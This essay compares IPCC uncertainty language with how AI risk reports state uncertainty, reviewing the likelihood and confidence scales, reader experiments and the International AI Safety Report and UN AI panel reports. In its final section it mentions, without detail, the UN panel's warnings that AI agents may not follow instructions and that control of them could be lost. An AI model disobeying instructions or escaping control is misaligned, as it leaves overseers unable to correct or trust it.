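# IPCC Uncertainty Language as a Model for Communicating AI Risk

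## The IPCC's two scales and how authors are told to use them

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the United Nations body that assesses climate science for governments. Volunteer scientists review the published research and write its reports, and they attach a term to each main conclusion, or key finding, to show how sure they are. The IPCC has two sets of these terms. Likelihood terms such as "very likely" stand for ranges of probability. Confidence levels, which run from "very low" to "very high", grade how well founded a finding is and are not probabilities. The IPCC calls this vocabulary calibrated language, meaning that it defined each word in advance. Forecasters use "calibrated" differently, for someone whose 70% predictions come true about 70% of the time. The IPCC's usage does not imply that past statements have been scored in this way. Experts who advise governments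 on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) also have to convey how sure they are, often with thinner evidence, and they could borrow the IPCC's system.

Undefined words convey probability badly because people attach different numbers to them. Intelligence analysts noticed this before climate scientists did. In March 1951, a US intelligence estimate described a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia as a "serious possibility". In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), Sherman Kent recalled that he had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour, but readers at the State Department had taken the phrase to mean far less. The colleagues who had approved the wording with him had meant anything from 20% to 80%. Kent drew up a table of five terms with odds attached, but met too much resistance to make it standard. David Wark surveyed intelligence analysts for *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*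 and found that they broadly agreed on "probable" but disagreed about many other terms.

### From the first guidance to the 2010 note

The IPCC publishes a full assessment every six or seven years, in volumes by three Working Groups. Working Group I covers the physical science, Working Group II the impacts of climate change and adaptation to them, and Working Group III ways of cutting emissions. Their authors had no common way of stating uncertainty until 2000, when Richard Moss and Stephen Schneider wrote a guidance paper for the Third Assessment Report. *Characterizing Uncertainty and "Levels of Confidence" in Climate Assessment*, in the IPCC's 2001 report, describes two worries behind the guidance. One was that outsiders would mistake slight disagreements among experts for fundamental disputes, and the other was how to combine individual judgements into a group position.

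Moss and Schneider proposed a numerical confidence scale (5% or less for "very low", 33 to 67% for "medium", 95% or more for "very high") and a few terms for the state of the evidence, from "speculative" to "well established". They also asked authors to include a traceable account in the chapter, explaining how they reached each rating. Working Group II adopted most of this. Working Group I, which had more statistical evidence, devised a separate likelihood scale, and Working Group III used no calibrated language.

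For the Fourth Assessment, the IPCC (2005) issued a four-page note with three scales. The first described evidence and agreement in words. The second expressed confidence as the chance that a statement was correct, with "very high" meaning at least 9 in 10, "high" about 8 in 10, and "medium" about 5 in 10. The third, for likelihood, gave the probability of a well-defined outcome. The second and third scales both used probabilities, but authors had little guidance on how the two related.

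Suppose climate models give a high probability for some outcome, but the authors have only moderate confidence that the models include every important process. They could report the models' figure and add a confidence level for the models, or they could lower the likelihood term from "very likely" to "likely" to account for both kinds of uncertainty. The Fourth Assessment (2007) used both approaches. The chapter on the causes of observed warming lowered its likelihoods to allow for uncertainties that the studies had left out, without specifying by how much. In its summary for policymakers, Working Group II called human influence on many physical and biological systems "likely" in one sentence and expressed "high confidence" in it in another. Working Group III used only the terms for evidence and agreement, because it judged that its disciplines did not support numbers.

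The Fourth Assessment also contained a mistaken claim that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, and in 2010 the InterAcademy Council, a body representing national science academies, reviewed how the IPCC worked. Its committee devoted a chapter to uncertainty, and was troubled less by the Working Groups' different habits than by the vague claims some authors had rated. *Climate Change Assessments* (2010) cites a "high confidence" warning that rain-fed crop yields in some African countries could fall "by up to 50% by 2020". A small number of unpublished studies supported the warning, and the words "up to" arguably made it impossible to get wrong. Another "high confidence" passage predicted drier summers, more heatwave risk and more peat fires in Central and Eastern Europe, but gave no date or climate scenario. The committee observed that such a vague statement might well have an 80%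 chance of being true under some set of circumstances. If authors may rate vague claims, they can reach "very high confidence" simply by making the claims vaguer.

The committee thought Working Group III was right to avoid likelihood terms, because 22 of the 26 main conclusions in its summary were qualitative and the rest came from models whose spread of results was not a probability distribution. It recommended that every Working Group describe evidence and agreement, that authors document how they reached their ratings, and that they give probabilities only to well-defined outcomes supported by sufficient evidence. It also wanted authors to print numbers alongside the likelihood words and, where practical, to use formal methods for eliciting expert judgement.

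The IPCC was already revising its guidance when the review appeared. The heads of the Working Groups had met some weeks earlier, on 6 and 7 July 2010, at Jasper Ridge in California. The IPCC (2010) later reported that the dividing line between the scales had been unclear, which had led to inconsistent use and confused readers. The revision produced the *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010), which defines the system still in use in the Sixth Assessment. Its largest change was to remove the numbers from the confidence scale, so that only the likelihood scale now expresses probability.

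In the IPCC's *Comparison of AR4 and AR5 Approaches*, the Working Group heads went through the committee's recommendations one by one and could show a matching rule for most of them. The committee had asked for numbers to be printed beside the words, but the heads promised only that the Fifth Assessment would highlight the definitions more often and that authors would be told to give precise figures where they could. Authors could still write "likely" alone, with its range in a table elsewhere.

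### The likelihood scale

The scale has seven standard terms. Authors may also use three that the Fourth Assessment had introduced for limited purposes.

| Term | Probability of the outcome | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | Standard |
| Extremely likely | 95–100% | Additional |
| Very likely | 90–100% | Standard |
| Likely | 66–100% | Standard |
| More likely than not | more than 50–100% | Additional |
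| About as likely as not | 33–66% | Standard |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | Standard |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | Standard |
| Extremely unlikely | 0–5% | Additional |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | Standard |

Most of the ranges are nested, whereas Kent's bands did not overlap. Anything "very likely" is also "likely", because the range for "likely" extends to 100%. Nesting suits authors who can defend little more than a lower bound. A team that is sure the probability exceeds two thirds, but cannot say by how much, can write "likely". Readers learn less from the term, because it correctly describes both a 70% chance and a 97% chance. They can guess that the probability is closer to 70% only by assuming that the authors chose the strongest term they could support. The InterAcademy Council's committee pointed out that the additional terms create another oddity, because an outcome with a probability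 of 55% is both "more likely than not" and "about as likely as not".

Mastrandrea and colleagues also treat the boundaries as "fuzzy". Authors can still write "likely" when their estimate is 65%, which is sensible when the estimate comes from judgement. The scale is symmetrical, so calling an outcome "likely" implies that all the alternatives together are "unlikely". Authors can base the probability on sources such as statistical analysis, model runs or a structured survey of experts, and they don't need a long record of similar events.

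Two IPCC statements show what the definitions added. In 1995, Working Group I wrote that "the balance of evidence suggests" a discernible human influence on climate, and readers had to decide for themselves how strong that claim was. In 2007, it wrote that rising greenhouse gas concentrations had "very likely" caused most of the warming since the mid-20th century. The IPCC defines "very likely" as a probability above 90%, although readers often misjudge such terms even with the table of definitions in front of them.

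### Evidence, agreement and confidence

For every key finding, authors first judge the evidence and the level of agreement, whichever scale they use. They rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, based on its type, amount, quality and consistency. Evidence can include data, theory, models, expert judgement and an understanding of the mechanism. It is generally most robust when several independent lines of high-quality work support the same conclusion. The authors then rate agreement as low, medium or high. Agreement refers to how widely the scientific community accepts an explanation, so consensus among a few chapter authors is not enough for a high rating. Consistent results do not guarantee high agreement either, because several weak studies can reach the same conclusion without persuading many scientists.

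Authors rate evidence as limited, medium or robust and agreement as low, medium or high, which gives nine combinations. Confidence increases with both. When evidence is robust and agreement is high, authors should give a confidence level or a quantified probability. When only one of the two has the top rating, they should do so if they can and otherwise state both ratings, for example "robust evidence, medium agreement". When evidence is limited and agreement is low, they should state only the two ratings.

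The five confidence levels (very low, low, medium, high and very high) combine the judgements of evidence and agreement into one. No formula sets the level, so two teams could choose different levels for the same square of the grid. Mastrandrea and colleagues allow this, asking only that confidence tend to increase with evidence and agreement. They reserve "low" and "very low" for areas of major concern, where authors must explain why they are presenting such a weak finding. They also insist that nobody read the levels as probabilities or confuse them with statistical confidence intervals. In 2005, "high confidence" meant about 8 chances in 10, but it has had no number since 2010.

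### How a team rates a finding

Early in the work, before it has findings to rate, a team should identify where it will have to report a range of views and where it needs a collective judgement, and agree on a balanced way of reaching one. Groups tend to converge on an opinion and become overconfident in it, and they anchor on figures from earlier reports. The 2005 note had warned of both dangers but offered little remedy. Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest that each member write down an individual assessment of the uncertainty before the group discusses it. Otherwise important views may go unheard and the final range may be too narrow. They also encourage formal elicitation, in which experts give probabilities through a structured protocol, but they require neither practice. The InterAcademy Council's committee had pressed for formal methods because informal consensus tends to assign too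 little probability to extreme outcomes.

The authors then review the evidence, including possible flaws in the models or concepts themselves, a source of uncertainty that experts tend to underestimate. They rate the evidence and agreement, and use six criteria, lettered A to F, to match the wording and precision of the result to what they know about the quantity.

| Criterion | What the authors can establish | What they should report |
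|---|---|---|
| A | The variable is ambiguous, or its processes are poorly known or impossible to measure | Evidence and agreement only, with an explanation of the governing factors |
| B | Its sign, but not its size | A confidence level if possible, otherwise evidence and agreement |
| C | An order of magnitude | As for B, plus confidence in any assumption on which the estimate heavily depends |
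| D | A range | A likelihood or probability for the range if possible, otherwise confidence alone |
| E | A probability for an event or a set of outcomes | A likelihood or probability, normally with high or very high confidence behind it |
| F | A full probability distribution | The distribution as a graph or percentiles, with the tails quantified as far as possible, and the same confidence condition as E |

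The 2005 note had a similar list but called it a hierarchy, and authors were to work down it as far as they felt able. The 2010 version drops the hierarchy, and authors should instead choose whatever is most informative to the reader. For a poorly understood process, that may be a good explanation of what drives it, which falls under criterion A and has no confidence rating.

Whatever the authors choose, their chapter must contain a traceable account of the evidence and agreement behind the finding. The account may also cover how they reconciled conflicting lines of evidence and which assumptions they made. A reader who doubts a "medium confidence" in the summary can then check the chapter to see how the authors reached it. This lets readers criticize the reasoning, but it doesn't ensure that two teams would reason the same way.

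### Rules for using the terms

A likelihood normally presupposes high or very high confidence. The review committee had asked why a separate confidence scale was needed, since saying that we have very high confidence that a fair pair of dice is extremely unlikely to show two sixes adds nothing to saying that it is extremely unlikely. Mastrandrea and colleagues avoid this redundancy by letting authors omit the confidence level when it is high or very high. A bare "likely" in an IPCC report therefore means that the probability is at least 66% and that there is a sound basis for saying so. If authors do quantify a finding in which they have less confidence, they should say so explicitly. The dice example is also a special case, because everybody knows how fair dice behave. A climate model may omit a process that matters, so readers need to know how far to trust its probability as well as the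 probability itself.

Authors must never use "about as likely as not" to mean that they don't know whether an event will happen. The phrase means that the probability lies between 33% and 66%, and authors need as much evidence to say that as to say "very likely". If they don't have enough evidence for a probability, they should describe the evidence they have and the level of agreement instead.

When authors have enough information, Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer that they give a full probability distribution or a range such as 90 to 95% instead of a term from the table, because the terms are less precise. "Very likely," for example, covers both 91% and 98%. Framing matters even with exact figures, since people take a 10% chance of dying more seriously than a 90% chance of surviving, so authors can state both.

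Where one finding depends on another, authors should consider rating the cause and the effect separately. For example, scientists might be very unsure whether an ice sheet will collapse this century but understand very well what a collapse would do to low-lying coasts. A single rating would probably hide how well the damage is understood, whereas separate ratings would let a planner see that the uncertainty is mainly about the collapse itself. Mastrandrea and colleagues recommend separate ratings particularly for outcomes with severe consequences.

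Because of the same concern with severe consequences, IPCC authors are also told to report the tails of a distribution, the improbable values at either end. Risk depends on consequence as well as probability, so an outcome with a 2% chance can matter more than the most probable one if it is large, lasting or irreversible. Authors should give numbers for the tails when possible and a qualitative assessment when not. The Fourth Assessment had already done this with incomplete knowledge. It judged that the long-run warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide was "likely" to be between 2 and 4.5°C and "very unlikely" to be below 1.5°C. It gave no likelihood for values substantially above 4.5°C but said they could not be excluded. The same report did less well on sea level. It left the rapid flow of ice sheets out of its projections and merely noted the omission. *Uncertainty* (2022), a chapter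 in a Cambridge University Press book on the IPCC, treats this as a serious gap, because a levee built for the middle of the range differs greatly from one built for the top. The chapter also traces the encouragement to report tails in the later guidance.

Authors can drop the qualifiers when the evidence is overwhelming. The Fourth Assessment called the warming of the climate system "unequivocal" without assigning it a likelihood.

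### The note in the Sixth and Seventh Assessments

The IPCC kept the 2010 note for its Sixth Assessment, whose first volume appeared in 2021, although authors have applied it unevenly. By then, governments were also using the terms in negotiations. They approve each summary for policymakers line by line, and at the 2021 session, according to *Uncertainty*, Saudi Arabia's delegates repeatedly challenged wording that was not calibrated and objected to "unequivocally". German delegates, by contrast, asked why the authors had called a result "virtually certain" when they could have stated it as fact. *Uncertainty* also includes the more basic criticism that requiring a calibrated term for each key finding makes research that is hard to rate this way, including much interpretive social science and Indigenous knowledge, less likely to become a key finding.

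The IPCC is now preparing its Seventh Assessment, and its material from early 2026 suggests that the existing guidance will continue to apply. *Background material* (Skea, Pichs Madruga and colleagues, 2026), a briefing paper for a February workshop on assessment methods that the IPCC has not endorsed, still cites the 2010 note as the basis for confidence statements. The workshop aimed partly to recommend how systematic reviews, which search and appraise the literature by explicit rules, could strengthen the assessment of uncertainty. Any change would come when the work is well advanced, because the IPCC (2026) scheduled expert review of Working Group I's first full draft for 10 August to 2 October.

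Michael Mastrandrea, the 2010 note's first author, has joined a proposal to tighten its use. Miersch, Lamb and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation*, argue that IPCC authors find the framework hard to apply and often rely on expert judgement when they should use a transparent, repeatable process. They propose deriving confidence statements from systematic reviews. Their approach covers quantitative studies of how climate policies have performed, which inform Working Groups II and III, and includes intermediate steps for topics that do not yet have a systematic review.

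## How readers interpret the likelihood terms

Readers may attach different numbers to the likelihood terms than the IPCC does, even when authors apply the terms consistently. Psychologists have tested this mainly by showing people sentences from IPCC reports and asking what probability the authors meant. They usually measure the consistency rate, the share of readers' estimates that fall inside the range the IPCC defined.

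### Experiments with IPCC sentences

Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, recruited 223 volunteers around the University of Illinois, about 60% of them students. Each volunteer read 13 sentences based on the 2007 assessment and, for each one, gave a best estimate of the intended probability and the lowest and highest values they thought could have been meant. A control group had no guidance, while a "translation" group could open the IPCC's table of definitions at any time by clicking a button. Two more groups saw a range beside each term, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)", a format called verbal-numerical. One group saw the IPCC's own ranges and the other saw narrower ones, 5 or 10 percentage points wide.

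Access to the table helped only a little. Budescu and colleagues first counted readers as consistent only if both their lowest and highest values lay inside the IPCC's range. For "very likely", 3% of the control group and 6% of the translation group, which had the table, were consistent. For "unlikely", 9% and 24% were. The test is strict, because a reader whose lowest value for "very likely" was 89% would fail it. But without printed ranges, 53% of readers' best estimates also fell outside the IPCC's definitions.

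The IPCC defines "very likely" as 90 to 100%, but among readers who saw no printed range, the median best estimate was 86%. The typical reader therefore allowed a 14% chance that the statement was wrong, when the IPCC meant at most 10%. That error is small, but many readers were much further off. In one sentence, the IPCC called it very likely that Northern Hemisphere temperatures in the second half of the 20th century were higher than in any other 50-year period of the past 500 years. Budescu and colleagues doubted that the IPCC meant anything below 70%, yet a quarter of their readers interpreted the term that way. Those readers allowed more than a 30% chance of error, over three times the maximum under the IPCC's definition.

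Readers did worse with the low terms. The median for "very unlikely" was 33%, the same as for "unlikely", although the IPCC's range for "very unlikely" stops at 10%. Awkward wording might explain some of this. Budescu and colleagues had reworded several sentences to get enough negative terms, and a few contained double negatives, such as one saying that heatwaves were very unlikely *not* to become more frequent. A confused reader could easily have given the probability of the opposite event. But the researchers found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same term, which suggests the double negatives were not the main problem.

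In a 2012 follow-up, Budescu's group found that readers' interpretations varied with their ideology and their views on climate change. People who believed more firmly in climate change read higher probabilities into predictions of it. The verbal-numerical format helped readers whatever their views. However, Juanchich, Shepherd and Sirota (2020), in *Negations in uncertainty lexicon affect attention, decision-making and trust*, tested 196 American online workers and 198 British students and found that neither environmental attitudes nor belief in climate change predicted how they read the terms. Both samples leaned towards accepting climate change, so they may have contained too few doubters to reveal a difference. The Illinois volunteers had shown no consistent pattern either.

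In the largest experiment, in 2014, Budescu and three colleagues surveyed 25 samples in 24 countries and 17 languages and obtained almost 11,000 valid responses. Participants read eight IPCC sentences containing "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely", and gave a best estimate and bounds for each. One randomly assigned group saw the sentences as they appear in the reports, together with the IPCC's table, and the other saw each term with its range beside it. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) gives the consistency rates for each term.

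| Term | IPCC range | Consistency rate with the table | Consistency rate with the range beside the term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 16% | 32% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 37% | 43% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 38% | 48% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | 19% | 37% |

The averages are 27% and 40%, the figures reported in news coverage such as FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*. In every sample, readers placed the terms closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Printing the range roughly doubled consistency for the two "very" terms and helped less with the other two. It also reduced the spread of answers, helped readers tell the terms apart and made answers more similar across languages. Most estimates still fell outside the range. Someone who sees "greater than 90%" and answers 80% presumably either skipped the number or mixed in a personal opinion about the claim.

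Consistency rates also vary considerably between experiments. Juanchich and colleagues likewise let readers click a button to see the IPCC's definitions, and found rates for "very unlikely" of 65% among the Americans and 44% among the British students, compared with 16% in the multinational survey. The sentences and samples differed, so 16% should not be treated as a fixed property of the phrase.

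### Is the pull towards 50% real?

Some of the pull towards the middle could be a statistical artefact. Suppose a reader understands "very likely" as 95% but answers carelessly. The answer can be at most 5 points too high but up to 95 points too low, so random errors lower the average. The range for "very likely" is also easier to miss because it is only 10 points wide, compared with 34 for "likely". Both effects lower the consistency rates for extreme terms even when readers understand the words correctly.

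Carelessness alone would not produce these results, however. Budescu and colleagues found that each person's estimates were stable across sentences using the same term, while different people's estimates varied widely. Random errors would have made each person's estimates inconsistent. A few wild answers would also barely affect the medians, yet the median for "very unlikely" was 33%, far outside the IPCC's range. Budescu argues that in everyday usage, "very likely" and "very unlikely" cover wider and less extreme ranges than the IPCC gives them.

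The artefact matters least for comparisons between formats. People were assigned to the formats at random and scored against the same ranges, so the higher rates in the verbal-numerical group show a real benefit. It is riskier to conclude from the table above that people understand "likely" twice as well as "very likely".

### Translation

Harris, Corner and colleagues (2013), in *Lost in translation?*, compared British and Chinese readers. They gave participants the terms without sentences or definitions and asked what probability an expert would mean by each. Their first study used 110 psychology students in London and 84 in Jinan. The second used people approached in parks in the same cities, 80 in London and 105 in Jinan.

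In both studies, the median Chinese reader put "very likely" at 70% and "likely" at 50%. The 50% median is further evidence against a pure artefact, since an answer in the middle of the scale can err in either direction. It also means the typical Chinese reader saw no difference between "likely" and "about as likely as not". British readers were generally closer to the IPCC's ranges, but only 37% of the London students and 20% of the London park visitors put all seven standard terms in the right order, compared with 6% and 9% of their Chinese counterparts.

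Harris and colleagues also found that the Chinese edition of the IPCC's 2007 assessment had mistranslated "unlikely" with a word that means "impossible", and 51% of the Chinese students gave that word a probability of zero. The researchers used a better translation for their main comparison, but they could not separate cultural differences from the effects of imperfect translation. They recommended printing numbers alongside the words, because numbers don't need to be translated.

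### Severity

Readers also interpret a likelihood term according to the event it describes. In *Using Specific Language to Describe Risk and Probability*, Patt and Schrag (2003) gave 152 science students at Boston University one of four short surveys. Half of the students played weather forecasters and described a 10% chance in words. The other half played viewers who heard that an event was "unlikely, perhaps very unlikely" and chose a probability range for it. In each half, the event was a hurricane striking near Boston for some students and early snow flurries for others.

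The forecasters chose stronger words for the hurricane than for the snow, but the viewers most often chose a lower probability for the hurricane (1 to 10%) than for the snow (10 to 33%). In ordinary conversation, speakers exaggerate serious dangers and listeners discount the exaggeration, so the two habits offset each other. The IPCC's definitions prevent authors from exaggerating, but readers may still discount what they read. Patt and Schrag warned that readers would then underestimate the likelihood of the outcomes with the worst consequences.

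Harris and colleagues cite experiments, including some of their own, that found the opposite. People read a *higher* probability into a term when it described a very bad outcome. The base rate, or how common the event is in general, probably complicates these results. People take a "slight chance" of rain to be higher in London than in Madrid, and they usually assume that disasters are rarer than nuisances. Patt and Schrag describe a medical experiment by Weber and Hilton that tried to separate the effect of severity from that of the base rate. When patients knew that several illnesses were equally common, their estimates first rose with the severity of the illness and then fell once it became life-threatening. The Boston students had no such information about hurricanes and snow, so some of them may have thought that hurricanes were rarer. The experiments show that context shifts the meaning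 of a term, but their results differ on the direction.

### Negative wording

Four of the IPCC's seven standard terms, covering everything from 0 to 66%, contain a negation such as "unlikely" or "not". Juanchich and colleagues compared them with positive phrases such as "a small probability". In two experiments with 100 online participants each, they asked how well each phrase fitted with reasons for and against an event. People found "unlikely" a better match for reasons why a landslide would not happen (vegetation holds the ground) than for reasons why it would (the slope is steep). This preference was weaker for positive phrases. The wording changed what people thought about, but for the low terms it barely changed the probability they inferred.

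The phrasing also affected people's decisions. Juanchich and colleagues asked 55 people to play a landslide expert and decide 48 times whether to evacuate an area. Players gained 20 points for evacuating before a landslide, lost 5 for evacuating needlessly and lost 50 for leaving people in place when one struck. They evacuated more often with positive phrases than with negative ones. Failures to evacuate fell from 11% of decisions to 6%, while needless evacuations rose from 17% to 31%.

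Players made more mistakes overall with the positive phrases but still scored more points, because missing a landslide carried a heavy penalty. Under that scoring, evacuating is the better choice whenever the probability of a landslide exceeds about 7%. If there had been a larger penalty for evacuating, the IPCC's wording might have led to better scores. The experiment shows that "unlikely" is not neutral, but neither is "a small probability", and an author has to choose one of them. Participants found the negative phrases more useful for making decisions, but they trusted forecasters who used the positive ones more and blamed them less when a decision went wrong.

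Authors cannot solve the problem by restating the claim with the opposite term. Saying that extreme warming is "likely not to happen" still draws attention to the chance that it won't happen, and "about as likely as not" has no opposite.

Juanchich ran eight experiments with over 4,000 UK residents, published in *Nature Climate Change* in 2025. The IPCC's wording could make the public think that scientists are divided and that their predictions are extreme or implausible (University of Essex, *Public trust in science undermined by UN risk language*, 2025). People often say "unlikely" in conversation when they disagree with someone, and participants took the word as a sign that climate scientists disagreed even when they did not (Gilliver, *How the UN's language around climate change risks is 'eroding' public trust in science*, 2025). They did so regardless of their political orientation or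 beliefs about climate change. Saying "there is a small chance" instead made people more confident in the prediction.

Readers who take "unlikely" to mean that scientists disagree are confusing likelihood with agreement. Scientists can all agree that an outcome has a 20% chance. The word is also most common in statements about improbable but severe outcomes, where this mistake does the most harm. Gilliver quotes Juanchich's example of a 20% chance of extreme sea level rise, which no coastal community could safely ignore.

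### Printing the numbers and redrawing the ranges

The verbal-numerical format has more evidence behind it than the other remedies. In the Illinois experiment, it reduced the share of best estimates outside the IPCC's ranges from 53% to 41% and moved the median for "very likely" from 86% to 90%. The median for "very unlikely" fell from 33% to 17%, a large improvement but still outside the IPCC's range. The format works better than a table partly because readers don't have to do anything extra to see the numbers. *Communicating uncertainty using words and numbers*, a 2022 review by Dhami and Mandel, reports that only about half of participants use a separate table or definitions that appear when they hover over a term.

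Readers also notice how wide the printed range is. In the Illinois experiment, those who saw the narrower ranges gave bounds for "very likely" that spanned 11 points, compared with 23 for those who saw the IPCC's full range. Authors could use this by writing "likely (66–85%)" for one finding and "likely (80–90%)" for another.

Another option is to change the definitions to suit readers. Participants in the multinational survey had also said what the four terms meant to them in daily life, without any climate context. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017) used the American answers to draw new boundaries between the terms, then tested these boundaries on British and Australian readings of the IPCC sentences. About 40% of the readings fell inside the new ranges, compared with 26% inside the IPCC's. They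 had not used British or Australian answers to draw the boundaries, so the gain is not just the result of fitting the data.

New boundaries would have drawbacks, however. The IPCC's ranges for the extreme terms are narrow, and readers' interpretations are more likely to fall within wider ranges, but wider ranges convey less. New boundaries would also make "very likely" in a future report mean something different from "very likely" in 2007. And boundaries based on American English may not suit other languages, given how Chinese readers understood "likely".

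Budescu proposed both remedies to the IPCC in a paper for its February 2016 expert meeting on communication in Oslo. He recommended keeping the seven terms but changing their ranges to match ordinary usage, without overlaps. Authors would print the range every time they used a term, and could narrow it when the evidence allowed. For example, if "likely" normally meant 60 to 85%, they could write "likely (65–75%)". The IPCC still kept its 2010 definitions.

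### The case for words, and what policymakers make of them

Authors could avoid the trouble these words cause by giving only numbers. Dhami and Mandel come close to recommending this. They describe the gains from printed ranges as moderate, and note that most people prefer to express uncertainty in words but to receive it in numbers. They think people who want to communicate uncertainty clearly should accept the precision of numbers.

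There are still good reasons to keep the words. Experts who cannot agree on a figure may be able to agree on "unlikely", and Patt and Schrag point out that the report might otherwise omit the outcome. A single figure can also suggest more precision than the evidence supports. For one-off events such as the collapse of an ice sheet, a percentage expresses a degree of belief, which many people find harder to grasp than a frequency. These arguments favour words over exact figures, but they are weaker against printing a range next to the word, because the IPCC's definition already commits its authors to that range.

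Context can still affect how people interpret a risk when it is given as a number. Patt and Schrag recount an experiment in which people heard that a traveller had a 30% chance of catching malaria. Those who thought the destination was Calcutta described the risk in stronger terms than those who thought it was Honolulu, and later remembered a higher figure.

Almost all of these experiments used students, online workers or members of the public, while the IPCC writes mainly for governments. Patt and Schrag acknowledged that highly trained readers might be less biased than their students. But professionals also misread probability terms, as State Department officials did with Kent's "serious possibility" in 1951. Dhami and Mandel report that security practitioners also underestimate high probabilities and overestimate low ones when they read them in words, and that some physicians use "possible"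 for a span of 63 percentage points.

Policymakers probably err in the same direction, but their consistency rates may differ. Delegates who negotiate IPCC summaries know the definitions well, but a minister who hears one sentence of a summary from an adviser is in much the same position as the control group in Illinois. Dhami and Mandel note documented cases of policymakers asking for single figures instead of ranges, so some would want more precision than even the verbal-numerical format provides.

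## How AI risk assessments state uncertainty, and proposals to use the IPCC's terms

AI risk assessments use many of the same probability words as IPCC reports, usually without a table of definitions. The two main international assessments of 2026 state uncertainty through undefined words, lists of gaps in the evidence and some forecasts made by others. British intelligence analysts do define their terms and apply them to cyber threats from AI. Few people have proposed that AI assessments adopt the IPCC's vocabulary. Proposals to copy the IPCC as an institution are far more common.

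### The International AI Safety Report

Governments at the 2023 Bletchley Park AI Safety Summit asked for the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI (models and systems that can perform many kinds of tasks). Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the second edition with guidance from over 100 experts, including nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations.

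The International AI Safety Report 2026 defines no likelihood scale in its introduction and uses "likely" for very different claims. Its summary says that general-purpose AI will likely automate a wide range of cognitive tasks, and that risk management measures will likely fail to prevent some AI-related incidents. It also uses the word for present facts that are hard to measure, such as adoption rates below 10% in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. The claim about incidents must be close to certain, since a single failure would make it true. The claim about automation has no date and no threshold for "a wide range", so defining "likely" would not be enough to make it precise. A 2010 review of the IPCC made the same criticism of vague findings.

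For the path of AI to 2030, Bengio and colleagues present four scenarios from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD).

| Scenario | AI systems in 2030 | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Do tasks that take people hours, but unreliably and with much human support | Passenger aircraft speed, which levelled off around 1960 |
| Progress slows | Useful assistants that can operate a computer but cannot robustly learn new skills | Antibiotic discovery after the 1960s |
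| Progress continues | Expert collaborators that complete many month-long professional tasks on a computer | Moore's law |
| Progress accelerates | Match or surpass people at cognitive work and pursue broad goals on their own | DNA sequencing from 2000 to 2020 |

They call all four scenarios plausible and give none a probability, because experts have little consensus on which is most likely. A government deciding how much to spend preparing for the fourth would want to know whether "plausible" means 2% or 40%. But the IPCC's rules also tell authors not to give a probability when they lack the evidence for one.

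The same chapter does include some numbers from a pilot study, in which forecasters estimated the chance that, within the next few years, AI would progress as much in two years as it did from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among experts in forecasting AI and 8% among superforecasters, who are skilled generalists. Both figures count as "unlikely" on the IPCC's scale, but using only that word would hide that the experts' median was two and a half times the superforecasters'.

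Another of the forecasts can already be checked. Experts in a study by the Forecasting Research Institute gave a 50% chance that AI models would solve 55% of undergraduate-level problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, by 2027, and 75% by 2030. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), published in July, gives the best score as 88%, up from 19% in January 2025. The 88% covers the first three tiers of the benchmark, which may not match the forecasters' set of problems exactly, but they plainly expected slower progress. One such miss doesn't make them bad forecasters, since outcomes should exceed a median forecast half the time. Nobody could have checked the forecast this way if the experts had used an undefined "likely" instead of numbers.

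Many of the projections are conditional. Bengio and colleagues report that AI agents could complete software tasks that take human experts 30 minutes, with an 80% success rate, and that the length of tasks they could complete had been doubling every seven months. If the trend holds, agents will manage tasks lasting several days by 2030. Bengio and colleagues give reasons why it might not hold, but no probability that it will. The projection also depends heavily on the doubling time. Four years of doubling every seven months turns half an hour into about 58 hours. The United Nations panel reproduces data in which a similar measure has doubled every 4.6 months since October 2024, and at that pace half an hour becomes nearly 700 hours.

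The chapter also gives two figures for how much the computing power used to train the largest models could grow by 2030. The opening summary gives 125-fold, and the main text gives roughly 3,000-fold if the current trend continues. Fivefold growth each year yields 125-fold growth after three years and 3,125-fold after five, so the two figures may start from different dates. IPCC authors would have to explain such a difference in their traceable account.

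Bengio and colleagues are more systematic about evidence than about probability. They list evidence gaps in each section on a risk. In the introduction, they separate risks with robust evidence, such as harms from AI-generated media, from risks whose evidence comes from modelling, laboratory studies and theory. This resembles the evidence half of an IPCC rating, but they don't use fixed grades.

Their section on jobs shows how prose can include findings that a label would leave out. National studies in Denmark and the United States found no link between AI and overall employment. Other studies found losses in particular groups. On one online labour platform, writing jobs fell by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2% within four months of ChatGPT's release. A label such as "medium evidence, low agreement" would be quicker to read, but it would suggest that the studies contradict each other,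 when they mostly measured different workers.

### The UN panel's preliminary report

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025, and its 40 members serve in a personal capacity. Their preliminary report has neither a likelihood scale nor confidence levels. The panel's mandate includes documenting scientific consensus and disagreement, but it describes its members' agreement only once, for the report as a whole. The panel says that they broadly agree and that none has to endorse every point. IPCC authors rate agreement for each finding. A reader of the UN report cannot tell whether the members agreed more about, say, the risk of losing control of AI agents than about the effects of AI companions.

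The most serious warnings are also the hardest to interpret. The panel writes that the gap between AI capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", and that science offers no guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions. At the launch, co-chair Yoshua Bengio said that science could not guarantee that increasingly capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm (United Nations, 2026). Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% and someone who puts it at 50% could both agree with all of these statements.

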